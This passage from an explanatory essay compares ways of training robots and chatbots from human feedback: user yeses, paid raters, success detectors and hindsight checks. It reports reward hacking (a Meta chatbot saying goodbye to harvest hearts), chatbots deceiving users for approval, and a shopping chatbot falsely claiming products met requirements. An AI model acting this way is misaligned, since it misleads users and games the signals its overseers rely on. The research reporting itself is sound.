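Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. The teacher was a program that knew the right moves, which let them vary how often it commented and how often it was wrong. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher and 1 means the highest possible reward. With a teacher that commented on every move and was never wrong, the voting method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Adding the feedback to the game's own reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. Adding feedback to the reward also caused loops. In Frogger, the program could get stuck when a yes was worth more than 1 point, and in the other game,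 Pac-Man went back and forth between two squares until a ghost chased him away.

Voting also worked with a teacher who was right only 55 percent of the time, scoring 0.21 and 0.16. With a teacher who was always right but commented on only one move in ten, it scored −0.01 and 0.02, so the feedback made almost no difference over the 300 games of the test. The other methods did even worse in Pac-Man. At home, where a user may say yes only once a day, too little feedback could be a bigger problem than wrong feedback.

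A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published this work, objected that counting votes turns them back into values. This is true in that D is a number and the method favors the actions with the highest D. But C determines how much each vote counts, so nobody has to choose the size of a reward for each new task. When Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger, the voting method still helped, while the rival methods, with settings tuned for the small game, had almost no effect.

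The formula's weaker point is its assumption that mistakes are independent. With C = 0.8, ten yeses and no noes make the chance that an action is wrong about one in a million. That would be reasonable if ten strangers had each judged a different copy of the same event. But if one tired user accepts a cup by the lamp ten times because it is not worth arguing about, the formula counts one repeated decision as ten pieces of evidence. It also gives a yes and a no the same weight, although a no is stronger evidence if she often says yes after failures but seldom says no after successes.

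### Praise compared with what the machine usually does

A third reading starts from the observation that people judge a performance relative to the learner's skill. A teacher who praises a beginner for hitting the right note will not praise a concert pianist for it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which people's feedback depended on the agent's current policy. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the people in these experiments watched agents designed to show good, average or bad behaviour.

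MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), interprets such feedback as an estimate of the advantage. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is the expected total reward after taking it, minus the expected total reward from acting as the policy usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a cup at the near edge of the table is worth 1 to a user and a cup by the lamp is worth 0.4. At first, the arm chooses each place half the time, so its average is 0.7. Relative to that average, the near edge has an advantage of 0.3 and the lamp −0.3. Later, the arm chooses the near edge 95 percent of the time, and its average is 0.97. The near edge's advantage falls to 0.03 and the lamp's to −0.57. A user whose feedback followed these advantages would nearly stop praising the near edge and complain more about the lamp, although she likes both as much as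 before.

Algorithms of the type called actor-critic already train a second model, the critic, to supply a number like this. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, f for the feedback and α for a small step size, the update for a single action is:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇log π(a | s)

In COACH, positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback changes nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy. They also used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) later extended COACH to agents that see only the pixels of the game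 Minecraft.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback: whether the action was the one the teacher wanted, how good its immediate result was, and its advantage over the current policy. They found that COACH could end up with a worse policy than necessary under all three, including the kind it was designed for. They also proved that a variant, episodic COACH, converges for all three. This is more useful for home users than a guarantee for one kind of feedback, because nobody knows in advance which kind a new user will give.

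### When the praise stops

Suppose the arm has learned to put the cup at the near edge. At first the woman said "perfect" every time, which the software scored as 1. In those early weeks the arm often missed the table, so when it put the cup by the lamp she praised the effort, which the software scored as 0.5. Now she either says nothing or mutters "fine", which the software scores as 0.3. The accompanying table compares the three methods with a simpler one, in which a developer gives 1 for any yes and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the average reward of 0.8.

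| Method | She says nothing | She says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0, minus the average | Near edge gets −0.8 and becomes less likely | Near edge gets +0.2 and becomes more likely |
| TAMER | No change | Predicted praise falls from 1 towards 0.3 |
| Policy shaping | No change | One more vote for the near edge |
| COACH | No change | Near edge becomes slightly more likely |

Simple weighting does the most harm, because it trains the arm to stop a behavior that the user has merely stopped commenting on. Knox and Stone avoid this by making no update when the trainer gives no feedback. They reason that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may be satisfied and have stopped training.

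TAMER has trouble with the faint praise. If each "fine" moves the prediction halfway from its current value to 0.3, it falls from 1 to 0.65 and then to about 0.48. That is below the 0.5 still predicted for the lamp from the arm's early days, so the arm moves the cup back there. She will presumably say "no", which will lower the prediction for the lamp, so the mistake should not last long. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they chose a learning method that can follow such changes. But they had not tested the idea, and a model that keeps old praise for bad actions alongside new praise for good ones is comparing ratings given under different standards.

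Policy shaping has the opposite weakness. After 60 mornings of "perfect" and "fine", D is 60. If her right hand then gets worse and she needs the cup on the left, she would have to say "no" 60 times to cancel the votes for the near edge. COACH keeps no tally of past praise, and each "no" directly reduces the probability of the action.

None of the three learns from silence, although silence can be informative. *Learning Behaviors via Human-Delivered Discrete Feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that some people mainly reward right actions while others mainly correct wrong ones. Its method gives each teacher one probability of staying silent after a right action and another after a wrong one, and infers which kind of teacher she is from her behaviour.

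Suppose the arm succeeds 80 percent of the time and works for two carers. Ann praises success, and is silent after 10 percent of successes and 90 percent of failures. Ben only complains, so he is silent after 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures. The odds of success start at 4 to 1. Ann's silence divides them by 9, which leaves a 31 percent chance that the arm succeeded. Ben's silence multiplies them by 9, which raises the chance to 97 percent. The arm could learn which carer praises and which complains from episodes where the result is obvious, such as when a cup ends up on the floor.

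This also explains why Gao and colleagues labeled inaction the opposite way from Han and colleagues. People who type with X2T are like Ben, so it is reasonable to count their inaction as 1. People who send hearts to a chatbot are like Ann, except that most of them are silent after nearly everything, so a missing heart is very weak evidence of a bad answer. The woman with the cup has changed from one type to the other over ten weeks, so a system that classified her in the first week would now count her silence as failure.

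### Learning without a theory of the teacher

Each of these methods can go wrong if its assumptions about the teacher are wrong. For that reason, Suhr and Artzi (2022) chose a simpler method in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* and tested it with many more people than the studies above included.

The experiments used CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower move around a shared 3D world and collect matching sets of cards for a joint score. The leader was always a person, who typed instructions such as which card to fetch, and the agent was the follower. While the agent moved, the leader could press a positive or negative button as often as they liked. They could also stop a hopeless attempt with a reboot button, which counted as negative feedback.

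Suhr and Artzi match button presses to actions by subtracting 0.2 seconds from the time of each press and assigning the press to the action under way at the corrected time. If the agent starts a turn at 3.0 seconds and steps forward at 3.6, a press at 3.7 counts toward the turn. An action gets a reward of +1 if it has more positive presses than negative ones, and −1 if it has more negative ones. Actions with no presses, or equal numbers of each, get no label, so silence again has no effect.

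This labelled only 63.1 percent of actions. People often wait to see where the agent is going before they judge, so Suhr and Artzi also gave each unlabelled action the reward of the next labelled one, if there was one within eight actions. They did not spread a negative reward back from the final stop, since stopping in the wrong place does not mean that every earlier step was wrong. They also removed some labels that the rules of the game showed to be unreliable, such as praise for picking up a card that made the set invalid. Coverage rose to 82.2 percent. In 100 instructions they checked by hand, about 7 percent of rewards were wrong, no more than before they spread the rewards.

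After each round of games, they trained a new policy from scratch on all the data so far, including earlier games between two people. An action with reward r contributes

c · r · ∇log π(a | x, o), where c = min(1, π_now / π_then)

Here x is the instruction, o is what the agent saw, and π_then and π_now are the probabilities that the old policy and the one in training give to the action. If the old policy chose a turn with probability 0.5 and the new one gives it 0.25, the example has a weight of 0.5. If the new one gives it 0.9, the cap keeps the weight at 1, so that training does not give extra weight to actions that have already become more likely. The weight is most useful for negative examples, because it reduces their effect as the bad action becomes rare. Without it, training could lower the logarithm of the action's probability indefinitely, with larger and larger effects on the policy.

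Apart from c, this is the same step as in COACH. But Suhr and Artzi do not assume that feedback measures advantage, and they keep using feedback from early rounds after the agent has become much better. If people had graded strictly relative to the agent's behaviour at the time, the early praise would have been for actions that later policies should no longer take.

Over 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7 to 82.1 percent. These figures come from other paid workers' judgments, not the players' button presses. After each round, these workers watched animations of a sample of instructions and judged whether the agent had done what the leader asked. Reboots counted as failures. The judges were experienced workers from the same pool as the players, so they may have shared the players' standards, but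 they had no stake in the games they watched.

Some of the gain could have come from players learning to write instructions the agent could handle. So Suhr and Artzi ran the first and last agents side by side, without telling players which one they had. The first agent now got 70.4 percent right and the last 83.6 percent. Players' adaptation thus accounted for about a fifth of the improvement.

Judging by their button presses, players seem to have graded the agent mostly on whether it was doing the task. As the agent improved, positive feedback rose from 44.9 to 60.3 percent of actions and negative feedback fell from 10.1 to 4.7 percent, so praise outnumbered criticism by more than four to one at the start and nearly thirteen to one at the end. The two should have stayed roughly in balance if players had compared each action with the agent's usual behaviour, as COACH assumes. However, these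 players were rewarding a partner in a fast game, and someone who has received her medicine in the same place for ten weeks may behave differently.

In a second experiment with five rounds, Suhr and Artzi varied the design. Spreading rewards to neighbouring actions gave 80.3 percent accuracy in the third round, compared with 78.1 without it, but the simpler version soon caught up. Discarding all negative feedback lowered accuracy more. By the fourth round, the agent that learned only from positive feedback was at 76.8 percent, while the one that learned from both kinds was at 81.0. An agent that began with a quarter of the usual human games improved from 34.8 to 64.2 percent, but players rated only 2 percent of their first-round games with it positively, so a home user might well have returned it.

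The players had good reasons to give honest and frequent feedback. They were paid, they knew that their feedback would train the agent, and a better follower meant a higher score for both. The game also required them to watch the follower constantly. Where users have similar reasons to help, CerealBar suggests that a developer does not need a detailed model of how they teach. It does not show how to handle users who rarely react or want something else from the exchange.

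### Reading what the teacher says

The methods so far either reduce a person's reaction to a number or start with a number. Language models can now read the reaction itself. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to train a personal assistant from whatever the user types next. The assistant, OpenClaw, is open-source and runs on the user's computer.

After the user responds to one of the assistant's replies, a second model, the judge, receives both messages and labels the reply as good (+1), bad (−1) or neutral (0). For example, "That worked" counts as good, and asking the same question again counts as bad. The system can run the judge several times and take the majority label, which becomes the reward. Because the system has only one reply to each message, it uses the reward directly instead of comparing it with rewards for other replies, so a neutral label changes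 nothing.

The judge also checks whether the user's message contains a correction worth learning from. "Thanks, looks good" doesn't qualify because it gives the assistant no information about what to do differently. When a message does contain a correction, such as "You should have checked the file first," the judge turns it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original request and computes how likely the assistant's own model would have been to produce each word of its reply with the hint present. Wang and colleagues call the model with the hint the teacher and the model without it the student.

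Suppose at some point in the reply the student gave "delete" a probability of 0.6 and "open" 0.1, and the hint changes these to 0.1 and 0.5. The logarithm of the probability falls by 1.79 for "delete" and rises by 1.61 for "open". The system limits these changes to −1 and +1, because a few extreme values could otherwise dominate training. It then weights them by how likely the student was to choose each word. If only these two words are considered and their original probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the results are −0.86 for "delete" and +0.14 for "open". The correction therefore applies to the individual word that went wrong, whereas a bare "no" would have lowered the probability of the whole reply.

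A vague or mistaken hint can greatly change the model's behaviour, so the system generates three hints and keeps the one that changes the model's most likely words least. In a test with a larger model, learning a preference took 12.5 sessions with this method, compared with 16.1 with a randomly chosen hint.

The main experiment had three users, all simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that did not look as if an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Each session had one task based on school mathematics, and the opening message never mentioned the preference. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the assistant's first reply met the preference in three sessions in a row.

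When one model learned from all three users together, it needed an average of 10.3 sessions with both scores and hints, 14.1 with scores alone, and 29.7 with hints alone. A hint contains more information than a good-or-bad score, but many messages contain no hint, so the scores helped more. This is encouraging for systems that collect only a yes from users.

The advantage over simpler alternatives is less clear. When Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each user, the combined method needed 15.0 sessions, while two systems that store notes about the user and leave the model unchanged needed 15.1 each. For the student, the combined method was slower than either, at 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 and 15.6. The woman with the medicine cup is the only user of her machine, so she might do as well with an assistant that writes down what she likes. However, stored notes make every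 later request longer, which retraining avoids.

The preferences were also easy to check. A reply was too short if it had fewer than 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and friendly if it contained phrases such as "well done!". The simulated student asked for a revision whenever the reply looked too much like AI, and never got tired or accepted a reply that was only close. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could corrupt a model that learns directly from its users, and call for stronger filtering of the training data.

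A judge model has less information when the woman with the cup says only "thanks". If it receives just a record of the arm's movements and her reply, it will probably score the episode +1 whether she can reach the cup or has decided to wait for her sister.

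## The case for other judges: paid raters, sensors and later checks

A camera over the woman's bed could record where the cup ended up, and a carer could check on her afterwards. Many researchers would rather train machines on checks like these, because the person who receives a service often can't judge it well.

She may be unable to see the result if the rim of the cup hides whether the tablet is inside. She may lack expertise, such as a therapist's knowledge of what her diagnosis is likely to require. The machine may also ask too early. She answers "Is that right?" as the gripper opens, and may find the cup out of reach once she has turned over. Her opinion may also depend on what the machine has told her. For example, someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy usually rates the advice before the television arrives.

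### How RLHF uses paid raters

In RLHF, people who did not make the request do the grading. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the work it is meant to do, typically instructions with suitable responses. The fine-tuned model is called the reference model, π_ref.

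Next, raters compare outputs. For a request x, a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. Call the preferred answer y₁ and the other y₂. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the difference between the scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

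If two answers score 2 and 1, raters should prefer the first 73 percent of the time. If the scores are equal, raters should prefer each answer half the time. Nobody can observe these scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices the raters made. The estimates are only relative, because adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the predicted choices. A comparison can therefore show which of two cups is in the better place, but not whether the user can reach either one.

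Finally, developers train the policy π to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how much that movement costs. Without the penalty, the policy might raise its reward at the expense of other things developers want, such as grammatical text. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

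π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, and the reward model scores A 0 and B 1. With β = 1, the probability of B rises to about 0.40. With β = 0.25, it rises to 0.93. A small β lets the policy follow the reward model further, even where the reward model is wrong. X2T's rule for choosing words has the same form. The original gaze tracker is the reference model, and the estimated chance that the user keeps the word replaces the exponential.

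The mathematics of the two approaches is thus quite similar, and most of the difference lies in where the labels come from.

| | A user's yes | A rater's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The person who made the request | A paid person who follows written guidelines |
| What they see | The result, in the place where they need it | The request and two answers on a screen |
| When | As the task ends | Later, as a job |
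| Their stake | They need the result, and may want the exchange to be over | Their pay |
| Form | A yes, or often nothing | Which of two is better |

A paid rater judging a robot arm's delivery of a cup has no reason to approve it out of politeness or to avoid a second attempt. But she also has no use for the cup, and won't find out if her judgment was wrong. Asking raters to compare two attempts suits chatbots better than robots, because a chatbot can write two answers to one request in seconds. An arm would have to deliver the cup twice, and someone would have to put it back in between.

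### Training on single labels

A rater or a user could also give a single yes or no. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the methods known to work best needed comparisons, which are scarce and expensive to collect. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a label of good or bad for each output. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below some reference point.

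For each labelled output, KTO computes how much more likely the policy has become to produce it than the reference model was:

r = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

It then subtracts z₀, an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall, and assigns a value:

- λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good output
- λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one

Training raises the average value. Because z₀ is subtracted, the policy gains little from a crude change that makes a good output more likely but also shifts all the others. It has to learn what distinguishes that output from the rest. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell by 4 points.

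The curve σ flattens at both ends, which limits the influence of surprising labels. With β = 0.1, a good output whose r is 50 below z₀ has nearly 40 times less effect on training than one whose r equals z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because an approved output that has become very unlikely under the policy may have the wrong label. They admit that it may also be a rare example worth learning from.

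This would protect a robot from some false affirmations more than others. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so r is 0 for every output and every label has its full effect. A false yes loses influence only when other labels have moved the policy in the opposite direction. One careless yes to a cup by the lamp would therefore lose influence among many honest refusals. But if the woman always accepts the cup there because she is tired, there are no refusals to counteract her false yeses, and KTO learns them like any other preference.

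The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for an imbalance between good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. In the invented example of 1,000 deliveries, the woman said yes 820 times and withheld it 180 times, so each of those 180 would have to count between three and four and a half times as much as a yes. But 40 of the 180, or 22 percent, were successes, while only 7 percent of her yeses were false. Balancing the data in this case would give extra weight to her less reliable label.

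In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a common method that trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still did better than DPO when trained on only 10 percent of the good examples. Another test kept only one answer per request, which cut the data by 72 percent. A language model judge preferred the KTO-trained model's answers to reference answers in about 63 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for DPO, a difference well within the margin of error.

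Single labels can therefore be used in place of comparisons. But Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of the labels in these tests by splitting up comparisons, counting the preferred answer as good and the other as bad. The labels were still judgments by the same sort of people, in a different format, so the tests provide little evidence about labels from users who are busy with something else.

### Hearts and raters at Meta

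Meta has trained one chatbot on both kinds of judgment, which provides the most direct comparison available. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the users' signal partly because they correlated with users coming back. Among new users, a rate of giving hearts that was 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up.

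They trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a user would give a reply a heart, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Because hearts are rare, they raised their share to 10 percent in a training set of a million examples. To test the model, they had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average P[Love] score with the change in hearts when real users had tried it. The correlation was 0.95. None of these versions had trained directly on hearts, so the test shows how well the model predicts users' reactions when nobody is trying to raise the P[Love] score.

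Han and colleagues then tried to raise it. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot using P[Love] and two reward models fitted to comparisons by paid annotators, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
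|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

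This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often sent a heart as they left. The policy could therefore raise its reward by saying goodbye more often, without making people leave more contented. At one heart per thousand messages, a 28 percent increase adds 28 hearts per 100,000 messages, and those messages would contain about 2,100 more goodbyes. In simulated experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots deceived users to get a thumbs-up.

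Han and colleagues nevertheless defend training on users' reactions. They argue that a chatbot should serve its users, whose goals and values differ from those in the guidelines that researchers write for annotators. By this argument, the 16 percent fall in the helpfulness score doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot became less useful, because the score predicts what annotators would prefer. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where guidelines could easily miss what users want.

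The argument does not excuse the goodbyes, which Han and colleagues describe as a failure. Meta also did not rely on users' reactions alone. P[Love] gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the annotators' safety model to limit this bias.

### Who labels a robot's work

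The strongest recent results with robots also depend on labels from people other than the user. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, developed a training method called RECAP. They measured success by having raters judge each episode on several aspects of quality, then combined the answers into one label. The tasks had written definitions. A double espresso, for example, had to be ready within 200 seconds, without spills or a dropped portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee). Practice with RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failures.

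A strict definition of success can teach a robot things that a user's thanks might not. In one test, Amin and colleagues laid out a T-shirt in a way that often made the existing policy fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time. A customer who received a neat shirt with the collar underneath might well have said thank you. Folds that took longer than 200 seconds also counted as failures, though a person at home might not mind the wait. Written rules make raters more consistent, but the raters are then applying the developer's standard, not the user's.

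RECAP also learns from takeovers. An expert watches some of the episodes and takes remote control of the arms when the robot goes wrong. For box assembly, each round consisted of 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers. Training treats every expert action as good, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct the robot well, but concede that even experts are inconsistent and that stepping in disrupts the task. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's practice to improve finer details such as speed.

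A takeover carries much more information than a no because it shows roughly when the episode went wrong and what the robot should have done next. But it requires somebody who is watching and can steer the arm, and the woman with the medicine cup can't reliably do either. A carer might take over for her, but a carer in the next room would step in only after a crash. A robot can also improve without takeovers. On the simpler laundry task, two rounds of unaided attempts raised successes per hour by 50 percent. That training still needed human labels, which Amin and colleagues would like to automate.

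### Programs that watch the video

A program can be trained or prompted to judge from a recording whether the robot did the task. Most of these success detectors are now vision-language models, which take images and text together. *RoboJev*, by the independent researcher Chen (2026), presents one that receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, and returns a probability of success. Each verdict takes about a quarter of a second, and a thousand cost about 19 cents in computing time, which is faster and cheaper than any paid rater.

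Researchers usually score detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector classifies correctly. If a is the yes-rate for successes and b is the yes-rate for failures, balanced accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2. Guessing gives 0.5. The woman with the cup, whose invented rates were 0.95 and 0.30, would score 0.825.

RoboJev scored 95.2 percent on 268 episodes from a robot model in its training data. On 459 episodes from laboratories and robots not in that data, it scored 78.2 percent, slightly below the 79.4 percent of the general model Chen started from. Training on robot videos had helped only with familiar robots. RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on the unfamiliar episodes, so a developer could not simply keep only its high-confidence verdicts.

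Other detectors show the same pattern. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The five detectors built to spot robot failures all scored lower than every general model except the smallest.

The detectors' performance depended most on the kind of evidence a task left behind. They did well when they could judge success by which object had moved. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole and the part of the image that shows this may be only a few dozen pixels. When Navasardyan and colleagues had the best model pick out the relevant region and then judge a cropped image, its average rose by 2.3 points. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. From one model's written reasoning, they also concluded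 that it tended to default to a verdict of success when the evidence was unclear. More reasoning did not fix this, and wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones.

Newer models appear to be better. No detector in FailBench scored above 0.78 on the episodes from ArmnetBench, a set of recordings from low-cost robot arms. Chen also used ArmnetBench and measured 93.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was given only four frames of each episode. The two studies used different samples, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Some evidence also suggests that detectors need no special training. *TOPReward* (2026) describes a method that scores success from the probabilities a general model assigns to its possible answers. On 279 episodes, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.0 percent for a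 detector trained for the purpose. Robots trained on these scores still did poorly, with partial-success scores of about 2 to 3 out of 10 on two simple tasks.

For training, what matters is whether a detector's labels contain fewer errors than the user's. Suppose a detector is right 77 percent of the time on both successes and failures, and judges the same 1,000 deliveries, 800 of them successful. It approves 616 successes and 46 failures, so 7 percent of its approved episodes are false. The woman's yeses were also about 7 percent false, and she approved 820 episodes instead of 662. Her rates are invented, and a real user could be much better or worse. But a detector at this level offers little advantage over a somewhat indulgent user. If it labels doubtful cases as successes, it also makes the same kind of mistake she does.

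Relying on the robot's own report could be worse still. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated episodes flagged as successes, with varied object position and friction. Of 500 such episodes on a task of passing an object across, 238 were really failures, as were 159 of 500 on an insertion task. Better sensors might catch some of these failures. Four of the collections in FailBench include recordings of force or sound, which could reveal contact that a camera misses, but the 13 detectors used only images and text. For the medicine cup, a pressure pad on the table would detect whether a cup is there more reliably than any of these models, though it could not identify whose cup it was.

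### Asking again once the consequences are known

With a later check, the user still makes the judgment, but she makes it when she knows more. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this timing changes what a machine learns. Someone who rates advice before acting on it is rating her own expectations, which an adviser can raise with words alone. Training on such ratings rewards the adviser for making people optimistic.

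Their remedy is to show the judge what happened before asking for a rating. They define two quantities:

- The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given what she believes after the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the benefit expected under a separate model of the world, which has no access to what the chatbot told her.

A chatbot can raise a user's immediate rating by misleading her, but it can raise the rating she gives after seeing the consequences only by changing what she goes on to do. Developers can simulate those consequences, so nobody has to buy a bad television to produce training data. The model of the world used in the simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors do not depend on the chatbot's words, so the chatbot cannot exploit them through flattery.

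Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, a customer with one requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, chose among three products. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. The customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product was $400 scored 0.8.

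A language model simulated the customers during training and compared pairs of conversations. Some chatbots trained on comparisons made right after the customer's decision, and others on comparisons made after the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. One of these chatbots claimed that two products had 8K screens when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true benefit both rose, and the chatbot trained this way said that no product met the requirement.

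Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after buyers found out whether the product was what they needed.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
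| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were indistinguishable, although one chatbot had left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is stronger evidence against relying on a user's immediate yes than Meta's goodbyes, because it compares people's first opinions with their own later ones. Liang and colleagues present it as evidence against RLHF, but the feedback came from simulated customers who had just made their own choice, so it resembles a user's affirmation more than feedback from a trained rater with guidelines.

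Judging in hindsight also misses some errors. Participants who bought nothing got no further information, so no one would have noticed if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. The researchers could also look up whether a product met each participant's requirement because they had assigned it themselves, but most of what people want is harder to check.

The gain would probably be smaller for the medicine cup, since the woman can see where it is and the arm does not try to persuade her. Asking her an hour later could still reveal that the cup had been awkward to lift, or that she had never managed to drink from it. But by then her sister may have moved it, and her answer would reflect everything that had happened since the delivery as well as the thousand actions in it. Simulating the hour instead would require a model of how she spends her mornings. Liang and colleagues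 acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

### What the other judges do not know

The main objection to these judges is that they have no access to what this user wanted. A rater, a detector or a pressure pad can at most check whether the robot followed the instruction, so they would pass an arm that delivered the wrong one of two cups if the instruction fit both. FailBench does not test for this, because Navasardyan and colleagues left out cases where the robot's plan was wrong from the start. Han and colleagues' complaint about annotators rests on the same objection. A later check largely avoids this problem because the user herself answers, but only if somebody asks her and she remembers what she wanted.

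Supporters of outside judges can reply that many failures have nothing to do with private wishes. If the woman says yes out of kindness when the cup is on the floor, a camera image could override her answer, even though it can't show where she likes her cup.

The share of cases that are this clear depends on the setting. Chen also tested RoboJev on 200 videos that robot owners had shared publicly. One person had first watched each video and labelled the outcome. The outcome was clear in 135 videos, and RoboJev agreed with the label on 93.3 percent of those. In the other 65, nearly a third of the total, the person watching could not tell whether the robot had done its task, though whoever had set the task could probably have told at once.

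## How often affirmations are wrong or missing

A developer can use what a user knows about her own request only if she answers, her answer is truthful, and it is recorded correctly. The yes-rates in the medicine cup example were invented, but researchers have measured several of the ways a label can go wrong. Most of these measurements come from students, paid participants or passers-by who did not need the machine.

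### A robot that asked strangers for labels

In *SAIL*, Short, Allevato and Thomaz placed a one-armed robot behind a table in the atrium of a public building, with no researcher beside it. The robot put a yellow block into a red bowl, then picked up the bowl and tipped the block out, so nobody had to reset the table between tasks. When someone came over, the robot explained that it was learning and asked for help. After each movement it said "OK?" or "And?", and the visitor could press a green success button or a red failure button on a touchscreen.

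In six sessions of 45 minutes to an hour, the robot carried out 496 actions and collected labels for 163 of them, about one label every two minutes. That is 32.9 percent of all actions, but some of the unlabelled actions took place with nobody there, so the response rate among people who were present must have been higher than that.

In two pilot sessions, most visitors left after one or two steps, about a quarter of a task. Short and colleagues then had the robot ask for a label whenever anyone was present, instead of asking newcomers to wait. Most people still left after a few steps. One participant walked away without pressing either button, and the control program froze.

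The visitors recorded 95 successes and 68 failures, a success rate of 58 percent. An expert labelling the same two tasks in the laboratory had recorded 391 successes and 21 failures, or 95 percent. The expert labelled only laboratory runs, and Short and colleagues do not compare a visitor's label with an expert's label for the same action, so the gap does not measure how often visitors mislabelled actions.

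The robot may well have failed more often in the atrium, where people moved the objects out of its reach or tried to put them in its gripper. The visitors may also have used a different standard from the expert's. The robot asked them to press success if an action "looked good" or "looked right", whereas the expert knew what each step was for. For example, a gripper that stops above a block may have completed its step correctly but look like a miss.

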